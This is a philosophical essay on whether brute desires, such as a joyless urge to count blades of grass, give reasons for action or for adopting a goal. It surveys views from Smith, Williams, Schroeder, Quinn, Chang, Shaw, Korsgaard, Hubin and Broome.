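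A common reply to the “shmagency” objection is that nobody can escape being an agent, because anyone who asks for a reason to be one is already acting. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that constitutivism doesn't depend on there being a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons without one. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), also thinks philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

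The appeal to inescapability helps Smith less than it helps other constitutivists. On his view, the plain counter is an agent whether or not he cares about his neighbours, so he need not call himself a shmagent. He can admit that he is an agent and ask why he should be a *good* one. Most of us belong to some kind that we cannot leave and whose standards we ignore. A man born with perfect pitch may be a poor musician and still have no reason to practise.

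Smith can reply that a reason just is a matter of what one's ideal counterpart would want one to do, so there is no further question of whether the counter has a reason to do it. Bukoski objects that this uses "ideal" in two senses, one for an excellent example of an agent and the other for someone well placed to advise us about what is desirable. Lindeman replies that the two are connected. An adviser who lacked the desires that protect her own capacities might sabotage her own thinking, so any good advice she gave would partly be luck.

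That is a reasonable ground for wanting an adviser to protect her own mind, but it is less clear that she also has to care about everyone else's. A ruthless adviser could know all the facts and reason well about what the counter wants, and a Humean would see nothing wrong with her advice. Smith has to say that her ruthlessness makes her less than ideal, which again depends on his account of robustness. Enoch discusses Smith's version in *Constitutivism on Rabbits Hats and Holy Grails* and allows that, if Smith is right, this version is better able than earlier ones to answer the objections raised against them.

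### What the argument would leave alone

If Smith's argument works, it helps with some of the cases that divided Parfit and Hubin. Smith notes that extreme agony can leave people unable to act. Someone who arranges to be in agony next week, or on a future Tuesday, is therefore interfering with his later self, and Smith can criticise him if he lacks a suitably strong desire not to do so. But Smith objects to the loss of agency, and he allows that a very faint pain does not interfere with anyone. A person who wanted faint pains for no reason could thus escape this criticism, though Parfit would say that the person was ignoring how the pains feel.

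Smith's argument does not establish that the desire for agony gives the person no reason to act either. It shows that he ought to have another desire as well, and Smith expects even ideal agents to have intrinsic desires that conflict and need balancing. If the desire for agony survived in his ideal counterpart, it might still give him some reason to act, as Hubin believes. But if Smith's argument succeeds, Hubin would have to give up his claim that desires a person lacks give him no reasons, because the man with no concern for his neighbours would still have reasons to help them.

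Most other brute desires would escape criticism. Smith now says he was wrong in 1994 to require convergence outside morality. He thinks even ideal agents would lead very different lives, and that they could choose how to live because their desires are arbitrary. Scarlet could keep her desire for mud, and many of Street's coherent eccentrics could keep their odd values, provided they also wanted to help others and not to interfere with them.

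Smith's coherence requirement linking pleasure with motivation does not count against the joyless counter's desire, although his lack of pleasure might seem to make it more vulnerable. Developing a suggestion of Bernard Williams's, Smith holds that if the thought of something pleases a person because of what the thing is like in itself, she should be disposed to bring it about. This rule applies to people who feel the pleasure but lack the motivation, and the joyless counter feels no pleasure in counting. Unless some other requirement of coherence removed his desire, Smith would have to say that he has a reason to go on counting.

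## Does a brute desire give a reason to adopt a goal?

Smith's view seems to imply that the joyless counter has a reason to go on counting, which many people would find hard to accept. Even if nobody can fault his desire, there may be no reason for him to spend his mornings counting.

On a desire-based view of reasons, people have reasons because of what they want, or would want under certain conditions. Heathwood counts Brandt, Smith, Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder among its defenders. On the opposing, value-based view, reasons come from facts about what is worth having or doing.

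### The case for desire-based reasons

In "Internal and External Reasons", Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. These motivations include loyalties and projects as well as desires. Deliberation can also correct mistakes, so a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Philosophers call reasons that depend on a person's motivations in this way internal reasons.

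Williams also discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family are wrong if no sound deliberation would take Owen from his present motivations to enlisting.

1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain why he did it.
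2. Nothing explains an intentional action unless it connects with something that motivates the agent.
3. Reasoning can give Owen a new motivation only if it starts from motivations he already has.
4. So Owen has no reason to enlist if he could not get there by reasoning from his present motivations.

Parfit would reject the third step, because he thinks a rational person could be moved just by recognising that something would be agony. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that there are no reasons without motivations. The joyless counter needs the converse, that a motivation is enough for a reason. Williams was inclined to believe the converse too.

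Schroeder defends the converse in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). Ronnie and Bradley have both heard that there will be dancing at a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. On Schroeder's account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote what he desires. The dancing is Ronnie's reason, and his desire is a background condition that makes it one. He need not think about his desires when he decides to go. Similarly, if a man wants to count blades of grass, the fact that nobody has mown the north lawn could be a reason for him to go there.

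This theory implies that people have a great many reasons. Schroeder accepts, for example, that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron and you need iron. He thinks this sounds false only because the reason is so weak. When people say there is no reason to do something, they usually mean there is none worth mentioning. He also denies that the weight of a reason is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so even a strong desire might give someone only a very weak reason.

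Another argument for desire-based reasons appeals to a regress, and Hume gives the classic example in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you then ask why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. But if you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Justifications cannot go on for ever, and the desire-based theorist says they stop at something the person merely wants.

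But the man's last answer was that sickness is painful, and a value-based theorist such as Norman can stop there. So the regress shows that some justification needs no further support, but not that a desire provides that justification. The joyless counter has no fact like the painfulness of sickness to cite. If his chain of answers ends anywhere, it ends at his wanting to count, but a value-based theorist will say that he never had a justification.

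Scanlon is a value-based theorist of this kind. In *Précis of what we owe to each other*, he allows that a person's reasons may depend on subjective factors, but argues that people almost never have a reason to do something because it would satisfy a desire. In *Reason and Desire*, Tanyi sets out one argument for this view, which is that people base their desires on reasons, and a desire can pass those reasons on but cannot add to them. If you want to see a film because it is funny, counting your desire as a further reason to see it would count the same reason twice. But a brute desire is by definition not based on a reason, so there is nothing to count twice and the argument does not apply.

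### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) does apply to them. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not in order to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss point out in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that this is not a reflex. Radio man, as they call him, will enter a room because he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes it is wired to explosives. In this he resembles the joyless counter, who looks for another lawn when the park closes.

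Quinn's example creates a difficulty for anyone who combines a desire-based view with the action-based theory of desire:

1. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.
2. Radio man is disposed in this way to turn on radios, so he desires to turn them on.
3. If desiring something always gives a person some reason to pursue it, he has some reason to turn them on.
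4. He has no reason at all to turn them on, even when doing so would cost him nothing.
5. So either the action-based theory is false, or a desire need not give a person any reason.

A desire-based theorist can reject the first step and say that radio man has no real desire. Schroeder, for example, thinks that desires also affect what people notice, so that someone who wants to dance finds the news about the party striking. If nothing about radios ever strikes radio man in this way, he does not want to turn them on. This reply preserves the link between desires and reasons, but it suggests that the disposition to act is not what gives people reasons, so the theorist has to explain what does.

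The theorist can instead reject the fourth step and say that radio man has a very weak reason, like your reason to eat your car. But even a very weak reason should matter when nothing opposes it. Suppose radio man has to open a door by pressing either of two buttons, one of which also turns on a radio in an empty room. If he has any reason to turn on radios, he ought to press the button that turns on the radio. Some people may feel that he might as well press it, since he is inclined to, but that could just mean that he has to press one of the buttons and his inclination will determine which one.

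Smithies and Weiss try to support Quinn's verdict with a general principle about the reasons that make an action rational given a person's limited information. They hold that someone has such a reason only if she could rationally conclude, by reflection alone, that she has it. They motivate this with Ned Block's imaginary patient, who has no conscious vision in part of his visual field but forms accurate beliefs about what is there. If he has no evidence that these beliefs are reliable, he seems to have no reason to hold them. According to Smithies and Weiss, radio man is in a similar position. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and when he reflects on it, he finds nothing in it that counts in favour of turning on radios.

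Quinn's opponents deny something close to the claim that he would find nothing there, so that claim gives little support against them. The claim about self-knowledge depends less on the point in dispute, but a desire-based theorist could reply that people often know what they are inclined to do without watching themselves do it. The principle also does not directly threaten Schroeder's theory, which aims to explain which facts are reasons, whether or not the person could know about them. For example, the man with the petrol has a strong reason not to drink it that he could not discover by reflection.

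### Seeing something good in it

Quinn thinks radio man lacks the thought that turning on radios is good in some way or leads to something good. Many philosophers go further and hold that people can desire only what seems good to them, a doctrine called the guise of the good. Yao (2019) explains in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that part of the doctrine's appeal comes from cases like the saucer of mud. If a man sees nothing good about having the mud, he seems to have a brute urge for it rather than a desire. Similarly, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash her hands seven times before leaving home without thinking it good to do so, and we would hesitate to say that she wants to do it.

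Michael Stocker objects that people sometimes want things because they are bad. Someone in a foul mood may set out to destroy something precious because destroying it would be terrible. Defenders of the guise of the good usually reply that he must see some good in it, such as a chance to exercise his power. Some add that the doctrine concerns only the form of human action and doesn't limit what people may see as good. Yao argues that this weakens the original case for the doctrine. If anything can seem good in the relevant sense, the doctrine cannot explain why wanting mud is harder to understand than wanting lunch.

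Yao proposes a different limit on human desires, namely that people can want only what humans naturally find attractive. Destruction can attract people whether or not it looks good to them, but some things don't attract anyone in any way, and Yao calls these adesirable. On this view, whether a man could want to count grass depends partly on human nature. Many people find repetitive tasks soothing, so at least the plain counter's desire seems possible.

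Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what it is for something to seem good. Joseph Raz thinks that a person cannot want something without believing it is valuable, and in some of his work Gregory identifies desiring to do something with believing that one has a reason to do it. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do*, objects with the case of Tom, who wants a slice of cake only for its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom believes this and concludes that the coating now counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. Gregory says of a similar case, involving a heroin addict, that what remains is a compulsion, not a desire. Shaw replies that a state can resist a person's judgement and still be a desire.

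Scanlon's version allows for people like Tom. Scanlon thinks that to desire something, in the ordinary sense, is to have one's attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in its favour, even if one believes they don't. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang doubts that desires need even this. She sometimes feels like turning a cartwheel as she walks down the street, without any tendency to judge that she has a reason to. A small child can want mashed carrots before she has any idea what a reason is.

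These objections are about what desires involve, but Quinn could give up the claim that every desire involves a thought of goodness. He needs only the claim that a desire without such a thought does nothing to justify acting on it. If that is right, the joyless counter has no reason to count, because he sees nothing good in counting. If he came to think that counting was good, that thought might make his counting rational, but his desire still would not do so on its own.

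### A felt attraction

Chang thinks that some desires, which she calls affective desires, can provide reasons without any such thought, because they essentially involve feeling attracted to something. She imagines a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and feels like eating the one on the left, though not because of anything about that bale. If it eats the one on the right instead, Chang thinks it has not done what it had most reason to do. The other reasons are evenly matched, so its attraction to the left bale must have been a reason.

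Raz comes close to conceding that a brute desire can give a reason. He writes that someone who wants a banana but takes an equally acceptable pear has acted irrationally. Yet he also thinks that wanting the banana consists in believing there is a reason to have it, and the person believes the same about the pear. Chang argues that the difference must therefore lie in the person's attraction to the banana. If merely feeling like something can give a reason in a trivial case, she sees no ground for denying that affective desires can give reasons for more important things.

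Smithies and Weiss agree that radio man lacks a felt attraction, and try to explain why this matters. Feeling attracted to an act presents it in a positive light, which a mere disposition to perform it does not. Some felt urges don't either, since someone about to vomit may feel that it is inevitable without being attracted to it. People can tell by reflection what they feel attracted to, so these feelings also satisfy the principle that radio man's disposition did not satisfy. The feeling need not be present all the time. A man who has always been revolted by tomatoes can sensibly avoid them at the salad bar while deep in conversation, because he is disposed to feel revulsion whenever he thinks about eating them.

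Smithies and Weiss accept that on their view even a yen to drink a can of paint gives someone a reason to drink it. If he knows the paint would make him sick, that reason is far outweighed, and they use Schroeder's explanation of why people would say he had no reason at all. They would presumably say the same of Scarlet and her mud, if she feels attracted to it. They disagree with Hubin only about people who, like radio man, have a disposition to act but feel nothing.

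### Shaw's objections

Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, distinguishes several meanings of "providing a reason". A mental state can present someone with a reason. For example, seeing an apple on the table puts her in touch with a fact that supports believing it is there. A state can also be the reason itself, as when an unpleasant pain is a reason to take a painkiller. Or a state can make an action rational without being a reason for it, like the false belief in Parfit's case of the hotel fire.

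Chang claims that an attraction can itself be a reason, but Shaw thinks the tie-breaking cases do not establish this. It would be puzzling if the donkey walked away from the bale it felt like eating, but puzzling behaviour need not go against a reason. Suppose a woman believes that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut, but does not conclude that the shop is shut. We would look for an explanation, such as tiredness. Yet her reason for concluding that the shop is shut would be that it is Sunday, not that she believes it is. Shaw suggests that ignoring an attraction is puzzling in the same way, because it is a sign that something in the person's mind is not working normally.

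Shaw objects to Smithies and Weiss that feeling attracted to an action does not by itself make the action rational. Suppose that a device in a woman's brain interferes with the mechanisms that normally regulate her feelings, so that she feels attracted to acquiring saucers of mud. Shaw thinks that her attraction gives no rational support to fetching one, even though it feels exactly like an ordinary attraction. Shaw compares the device to addictive drugs, which interfere with the dopamine system and can produce intense attractions that are less and less connected to any pleasure the person expects. Pain seems to be different, because someone whose pain is caused by nerve damage has just as good a reason to take a painkiller as anyone else in pain.

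Smithies and Weiss could reply, as they did about the paint, that the woman does have a reason to fetch the mud, though a weak one. And if she knows nothing about the device, it is hard to see why it should affect what is rational for her. Shaw agrees that rationality depends on whether an action makes sense from the agent's own perspective, and the woman's perspective might be the same as that of someone with a normal attraction to mud. Shaw therefore needs a reason to think that the cause of an attraction matters even when the agent is unaware of that cause.

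On Shaw's account, people have mechanisms that produce and regulate their desires. These mechanisms evolved because they moved our ancestors to eat, drink, find warmth and otherwise act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. People start with some innate desires and acquire new ones as they learn what is rewarding. Shaw assumes that people have prudential reasons to eat, drink and so on. When the mechanisms work as they evolved to, they therefore form a competence, or skill, at recognising some of a person's reasons, much as an archer's training gives her a skill at hitting targets.

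Someone who wants strawberries as she walks past a market stall, for example, finds her attention returning to how red and plump they are, and feels an impulse to treat these features as reasons to eat some. On Shaw's account, the fruit's redness and plumpness appear to her as reasons, not the fact that she wants it. She does not need the concept of a reason, so the account applies equally well to young children. The woman with the device also treats certain features of mud as reasons, but the device has disrupted the competence that would have made this rational.

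However, evolution selected these mechanisms for their effects on survival and reproduction, and what promotes survival and reproduction can differ from what is good for a person. A desire for a fourth doughnut may come from a mechanism that is working just as it did when sugar was scarce. Shaw can answer that the mechanism evolved for different conditions, and that a desire supports an action only if the person would respond to signs that something was wrong. But this answer doesn't settle how far people should trust attractions to things that had no place in human evolution, such as spreadsheets or mown lawns. Shaw's account is also neutral about whether reasons ultimately depend on desires. It explains how a desire can affect what is rational for someone to do, but not whether wanting a thing can make it worth pursuing.

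### Desires and coins

Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, suggests that desires only help people choose, much as tossing a coin does. He grants that having a desire can itself give someone a reason. For example, a man with a compulsion to wash his hands a sixth time may have a reason to do so because it will bring him relief. Archer doubts that a desire can also make people aware of reasons that exist independently of it, as perception does.

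Lin is buying ice cream for the first time and has to choose between chocolate and vanilla. She knows nothing about either and has no preference, so she tosses a coin and buys chocolate. If her roommate asks why she chose it, she can reasonably say that she tossed a coin, but that would not be a reasonable answer if the roommate asked why she *believed* chocolate was better. Archer infers that a coin can replace a desire without making a decision any less rational, but cannot replace evidence for a belief. He thinks that if desires supported decisions the way perception supports beliefs, replacing a desire with a coin would make the decision less rational.

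This argument is too quick. Lin may buy chocolate in either case, and a slight reason in favour of chocolate would not change that. It would affect whether she may still buy vanilla. Archer also considers this question, and agrees that if Lin wants chocolate and has no reason to ignore her desire, it would be irrational for her to toss a coin and buy vanilla because it landed tails.

Archer's explanation of why Lin should ignore the coin gives her desire no weight. Suppose that Lin has no preference, tosses the coin twice for no reason, gets heads and then tails, and follows the second toss. She has been irrational, because she chose a method that could easily give conflicting answers and then favoured one arbitrarily. Tossing a coin when she already wants chocolate creates the same risk of conflict. Lin can't simply decide to stop wanting chocolate, but the coin has only the authority she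 gives it, and she can take that away. So she should ignore the coin. Archer says the same about a friend's arbitrary advice. He observes that a hamster can act on a desire but cannot decide to be guided by a coin or a friend.

Archer's explanation works best when the agent ignores a coin toss or a friend's advice. In Chang's example, the donkey feels like eating one bale but eats the other, without having adopted a rival method of choosing. If this choice is irrational, the attraction to the first bale may have had some weight. If the choice is only puzzling, Shaw's explanation already accounts for that.

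A better test of whether a desire has weight is whether it can justify a cost. A coin toss can settle which of two equally good lawns to visit, but it cannot make it sensible to pay a bus fare to reach the farther one. The plain counter may sensibly pay the fare if he would enjoy the farther lawn more, but then his enjoyment, rather than his desire, may justify the cost, as the hand-washer's relief does in Archer's example. If radio man paid the same fare to reach a radio that was off, and expected no enjoyment or relief, most people would think he had wasted his money. It is harder to say whether someone could sensibly pay even a penny to turn a cartwheel that she felt like turning but did not expect to enjoy.

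### With and without pleasure

Nearly everyone in this debate can agree that the plain counter has some reason to count, if only because he enjoys it. Chang can say that the counter's attraction to counting gives him another reason. If he would enjoy two lawns equally but felt like counting the north one, Chang would say he had more reason to go there, whereas Archer would say his desire settled the choice without adding a reason.

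The joyless counter gets no pleasure from counting, but he may still feel attracted to it beforehand. Smithies and Weiss allow that someone might feel attracted to tasting a durian, a smelly fruit, and yet dislike the taste. Likewise, a man could lie in bed picturing the lawn, feel drawn to it, and feel nothing once he was there. If, as Smithies holds in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in imagining it, this man might well desire to count. Another man might feel nothing at any stage and just find himself heading for the park each morning.

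People could describe both men as having a brute desire to count grass, but the men are in different mental states. Carruthers similarly argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that affective desires are quite distinct from goal states, though many philosophers conflate the two. The man who feels nothing is in the same position as radio man. He has a reason to count only if a bare disposition to do something can be a reason to do it. On Schroeder's theory, he has a reason only if his state counts as a desire, which is doubtful if nothing about the grass ever strikes him. Quinn, Chang, and Smithies and Weiss would all say that he has no reason to count.

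Smithies and Weiss would say that the man who feels drawn to the lawn has a reason to count because of that attraction. Quinn would say that the attraction gives him no reason unless he sees some good in counting. Shaw's answer would depend on how the attraction came about and why it lasts. Following Peter Railton, Shaw holds that attractions set up expectations, and that when the mechanisms work normally, people become less motivated to pursue things that turn out worse than they expected. If the man has gone to the park every day for a year, has been disappointed each time, and feels just as drawn to it the next morning, this kind of learning may have failed. Shaw could then compare him to the addict and deny that his attraction supports counting at all.

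Even if Smithies and Weiss are right about him, his attraction this morning may not be a good enough reason to make counting his goal. It might justify counting for ten minutes when he has nothing else to do. But adopting the goal would commit him to far more than that, and he already knows he will feel nothing when he gets to the park.

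## Adopting a goal when reasons do not decide

A man can wake up wanting to count grass, and it would be odd to ask why he let the desire come. But making counting his goal is something he does. If he turns down a week's paid work to keep his mornings free, his wife can ask him to justify that, and it would not be enough to say that he woke up wanting to count grass. Her question is fair even if he drifted into the goal without deciding on it, because he himself kept turning down the work.

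The reasons for adopting a goal are usually much the same as the reasons for doing what it involves. Heuer notes in *Reasons to Intend* that philosophers widely accept some connection between reasons for intending and reasons for acting, though they disagree about what it is. But adopting a goal also leads a person to stop considering alternatives, arrange other plans around it and let people rely on it. Someone with two equally good goals may therefore have a strong reason to settle on one, even though nothing favours either.

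### Korsgaard on willing an end

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why people have to take the means to their ends at all. Most philosophers find this requirement uncontroversial, but she thinks they have said little about where it comes from. One of her targets is a view she finds in Hume, on which a person's end is simply whatever he wants most. Suppose that the plain counter wants to count the north lawn this morning but stays in bed. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

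1. A principle can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
2. On the view she attributes to Hume, the counter's end is whatever he wants most, and what he does shows what he wants most.
3. So if he stays in bed, staying in bed was his end, and he took the means to it. Nothing he did could have counted as a failure.
4. To find a failure, we have to distinguish his end from what he actually pursues. We might say that his end is what he has reason to want, or that it is what he "really" wants.
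5. Either way, we are claiming that he ought to pursue that end, and a principle that concerns only means cannot support this claim.

Korsgaard concludes that merely wanting something cannot require anyone to take the means to it, so willing it as an end must add a commitment. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains that on her view, choosing something means accepting a "law", a general principle about which features of one's situation give one reason to act. If the counter has willed the count, he has accepted that, say, an unmown lawn on a dry morning is a reason for him to go out. If he then stays in bed, he goes against his own principle. If he had only wished to count, he would have done nothing worse than give in to a stronger wish.

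In a later lecture, *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) similarly distinguishes having a desire from ranking it. A desire is part of a person's natural psychology, such as an urge or an attraction, and its strength does not settle whether she ought to pursue it over other things. Korsgaard says that an addict obviously does want heroin, though some people would say he doesn't "really" want it, as if careful thought would uncover different desires that he had all along. She thinks deliberation is for working out what he ought to want.

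Korsgaard also makes a much stronger claim in her 1997 paper, that nobody is required to take the means to any end unless some ends are required. The argument above does not establish this. The counter could commit himself to the north lawn, and fail by staying in bed, even if no principle determined which goals he or anyone else should have. Korsgaard needs the further premise that people cannot commit themselves to anything without accepting more general principles, which she thinks include Kant's moral law.

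### Hubin's reply

In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) compares the view Korsgaard attacks to the king in *The Little Prince*, who waits until sunset to command the sun to set. He agrees that commands like these guide nobody, but he denies that people who base reasons on desires have to define a person's ends by what she does.

Hubin's example is Amelia, who keeps saying things that provoke her overbearing mother, although she wants to avoid conflict. Her behaviour works against something she wants, so she has a reason to change it. A goal she pursues can also be a mistake by her own standards. Suppose she most wants a healthy relationship with her mother, and pursues harmony because she thinks it will lead to one. If standing up to her mother is the only way to improve the relationship, Amelia has reason to give up pursuing harmony. Hubin does not need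 to say in either case that her deepest desires are themselves rational.

Korsgaard's remaining objection is that reasons cannot pass from ends to means unless there is first a reason for the ends. Hubin answers with an analogy to H. L. A. Hart's theory of law. A parking regulation may be legally valid because a council made it under powers that a more basic law conferred. The chain stops at a fundamental rule that officials accept. Hart thinks it makes no sense to ask whether that rule is itself legally valid, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Similarly, Hubin says, an action is rationally advisable for someone if it is suitably related to what she values for its own sake. Her valuing it is a brute fact, neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself.

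This position is coherent, but Hubin accepts that it makes "rationally advisable" only modest praise. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in this sense. So someone who asks what to do, and not just what would serve her present values, needs more than Hubin's theory offers. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also holds that an agent can have an instrumental reason because she wants something, but presents this as a defence of Kant.

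Hubin shows that a person can fail by the standard of her own desires, but it is less clear that he can explain what adopting a goal adds. A woman who would love to see Antarctica is not at fault for never booking a ship. Hubin can say that her other interests outweigh the reason she has to book. Now suppose she decides to go this winter, knows she must book by Friday, and lets Friday pass without changing her plan. Missing the deadline may serve her values very well if she would be happier at home, but she was still incoherent while she intended to go. She could have avoided the incoherence by giving up the trip, but not by pointing out that other things mattered more. Korsgaard seems right that desire alone does not explain this incoherence.

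### Commitment without approval

Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that people choose as well as desire, and that nobody has to take the means to something she merely happens to want. But he denies that choosing something involves endorsing it. The reluctant counter chooses to go out to the grass while judging that he should stay with his family, so he has not committed himself to the principle that he ought to count. Wallace also mentions the skill people put into procrastinating. A man avoiding his tax return may plan a thorough reorganisation of the kitchen and take every step it requires, without thinking that he should be doing it.

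Korsgaard has said that such people treat the moment as an exception. Wallace finds this unclear. If the reluctant counter thinks it is all right to give in today, he isn't acting against his judgement. If he doesn't think so, he is knowingly breaking the principle he accepts, and his choice has no other principle to express.

She also argues that people must be able to fail to follow through on a choice, and that only a general principle makes sense of this failure. But a plan seems to be enough to explain it. If a tourist decides to stop at a café to rest her feet, then forgets or walks past it, she has failed to do what she chose, whether or not she thought there was anything good about stopping. On this simpler account, adopting a goal means committing oneself to a plan, which even the joyless counter can do.

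### Picking

Sometimes a person has good reason to take one of several things but no reason to take any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of sweets that all look the same to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. In "Picking and Choosing", she and Sidney Morgenbesser call this picking. It would be silly to go without a sweet because you could not justify taking one in particular. Picking is justified because you have reason to take some sweet, and reaching for the nearest is as good a way as any.

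Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, explains that choosing, unlike picking, means deciding on the basis of reasons. He then quotes a definition on which people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take. The two descriptions give different results when someone has a brute desire. Suppose some sweets are identical except for their wrappers, and you want a red one for no reason. You have a preference, so by the quoted definition you choose the red sweet, even though you have no reason for that preference. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, accordingly distinguishes picking from selection based on brute desire, and from tossing a coin or following a hunch.

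Taking the red sweet is not irrational. If any sweet would have done, you need no special justification for taking the one your desire led you to, whether the desire added a reason or merely settled the choice. The plain counter may be in the same position when he wonders which of two equally pleasant lawns to make his summer project. He has reason to start on one, since he will enjoy neither if he spends the summer deciding.

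Picking can justify a goal only if the alternatives are equally good. If the man who counts without enjoying it could spend his mornings swimming, which he would enjoy, the two options are not equally good, and he can't defend counting by saying that he had to do something.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Suppose Mara has two job offers, one teaching physics near her parents and the other as a diving instructor abroad. Teaching would be useful and secure, and diving would give her the sea and a good deal of freedom. After months of thought, she cannot say that either is better. The school then raises its offer by £500 a year, which makes the teaching job better than it was, but she still cannot say that it is better than diving. So the jobs, unlike the sweets, do not seem to be equally good. If they were, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice, just as a slightly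 bigger sweet would be the one to take.

Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. One of Mara's jobs may really be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and she just can't tell. But this is less plausible if she knows both jobs well and no further fact would help. Raz thinks that in many ordinary choices, reasons make several options eligible but don't determine which one to choose. The person then takes one of them because she wants to, or simply because she decides to, and she has not acted irrationally.

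Now suppose that Mara also has a brute desire to be under water. On Raz's view, this desire may settle her choice in favour of diving without making it irrational. But it may be safe to rely on such a desire when choosing between sweets and not when choosing between careers. If the desire arose this morning, after a film about coral reefs, she has reason to wait a month and see whether it lasts. If she signs the contract tonight, she could be adopting an eligible goal in an irrational way.

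### Chang on commitment

Chang thinks that people in Mara's position can do more than let a desire determine their choice. In an earlier paper, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she distinguishes reasons given to us from reasons we make by an act of will. She observes that some people have most reason to work on Wall Street, and others to teach, take up scuba diving or work for political causes. She doubts that "passive" facts about their psychology can explain these differences, because the differences seem to express who they are. A brute desire is a passive fact because it happens to a person, whereas a commitment is something the person does.

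Chang's main example of commitment comes from love. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) imagines that Harry wants to see a Broadway show and is $50 short. You have no reason to pay for a stranger's ticket, but you may have one if Harry is your lover or your friend. Chang thinks that the lover has this special reason because she has committed herself, often without announcing it, and that her will is therefore the source of the reason. Promises work differently, because there is already a norm that people should keep them, and making a promise brings you under it. The lover's commitment creates a reason rather than meeting the conditions of an existing norm.

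Many people will suspect that something else explains the $50. Harry has helped you in the past, expects you to help him now, and will be hurt if you refuse. Chang's view is most distinctive where such facts do not settle what to do, as in Mara's case. If Mara commits herself to diving, Chang would say, she can make the freedom of the work count for more in her own case, and so make diving what she has most reason to do.

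### The bootstrapping objection

The worry is that this is bootstrapping, as in Darwall's case of the murderer with the cleaver. If intentions were reasons, an action that nothing justified yesterday could become one you ought to do today merely because you decided on it. Michael Bratman pressed this objection in his work on planning, and Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses it to argue that intentions are not reasons.

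Broome still has to explain why intentions matter to rationality. He replies that intentions subject people to requirements of consistency, including the instrumental one. These requirements are strict, but they don't imply that the goal is worth having. In an interview with 3:AM, Broome compares an intention to a contract, which matters legally because the law requires people to fulfil the contracts they make.

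Chang can answer part of the objection by limiting the power. On her view, commitments create reasons only where the reasons given to us have not already settled what to do. Mara cannot make it right to dive with a damaged eardrum by committing herself to it, and the murderer cannot create a reason to use the cleaver. But this leaves the deeper question of how we could create reasons just by willing. Chang raises it in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* and argues that we cannot answer it by appealing to further norms or values. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, Chang (2021) proposes that an act of will can ground a reason in the metaphysical sense, so that the reason exists in virtue of the act. This specifies the relation between the act and the reason, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that the will has this power.

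### Mara's Monday

The two views lead to different verdicts on what happens next. On Sunday evening Mara commits to diving. She has told nobody and spent nothing. On Monday morning the school rings to offer her another £500.

According to Chang, Mara now has more reason to dive than to teach, so accepting the school's offer would go against the balance of her reasons if her commitment stands. On Broome's view, her decision has given her no reason. The jobs are still incommensurable, so her reasons permit her to take the school's offer, provided she gives up her intention to dive. She would be irrational only if she accepted the post while still intending to start abroad in September.

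Most people would probably not call Mara irrational for changing her mind on Monday. That favours Broome, although Chang could say that someone who leaves for £500 was never really committed. But this reply makes Chang's view hard to test, because whenever Mara abandons diving without qualms, we can conclude that she had no commitment to go against.

A longer version of the story is more favourable to Chang. Mara spends a year and most of her savings on diving, changes to teacher training, drops that after a year, and goes back to diving. Each move is between careers that she could not rank on their merits, yet she ends up poor and established in neither. Chang can say that she repeatedly went against reasons she had made for herself. But there is a more ordinary explanation. Once Mara has spent a year on one career, she loses more by switching, and after two changes she has good evidence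 that she will change again. Bratman's work also suggests that people need fairly stable plans to do anything that takes more than an afternoon. These are all given reasons, so they explain most of what is wrong with her conduct without assuming that she can create new ones. They don't explain why somebody who stays in diving might sincerely say that it has become the right life *for her*. Chang takes that thought literally, while a critic has to treat it as a report of how attached she has become.

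### Arational desires and irrational adoptions

Suppose instead that before Mara signs, a specialist tells her that regular diving is very likely to destroy her hearing. Her unreasoned desire to be under water has not changed. If she signs without considering the warning, she adopts the goal irrationally, because she has ignored a strong reason against it that she knew about. Hubin can accept this, since Mara also values music and conversation, and deafness would deprive her of both.

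If the specialist had mixed up two patients' results and told her that her ears were fine, she would be no more irrational than the diner who could not know about the salmonella. A harder case is a woman who reads the letter carefully, thinks about living without hearing, and decides that a few years in the sea are worth it. She has not ignored anything. To call her irrational, a critic has to say that she gave her hearing too little weight, which relies on a view about what hearing is worth regardless of whose it is.

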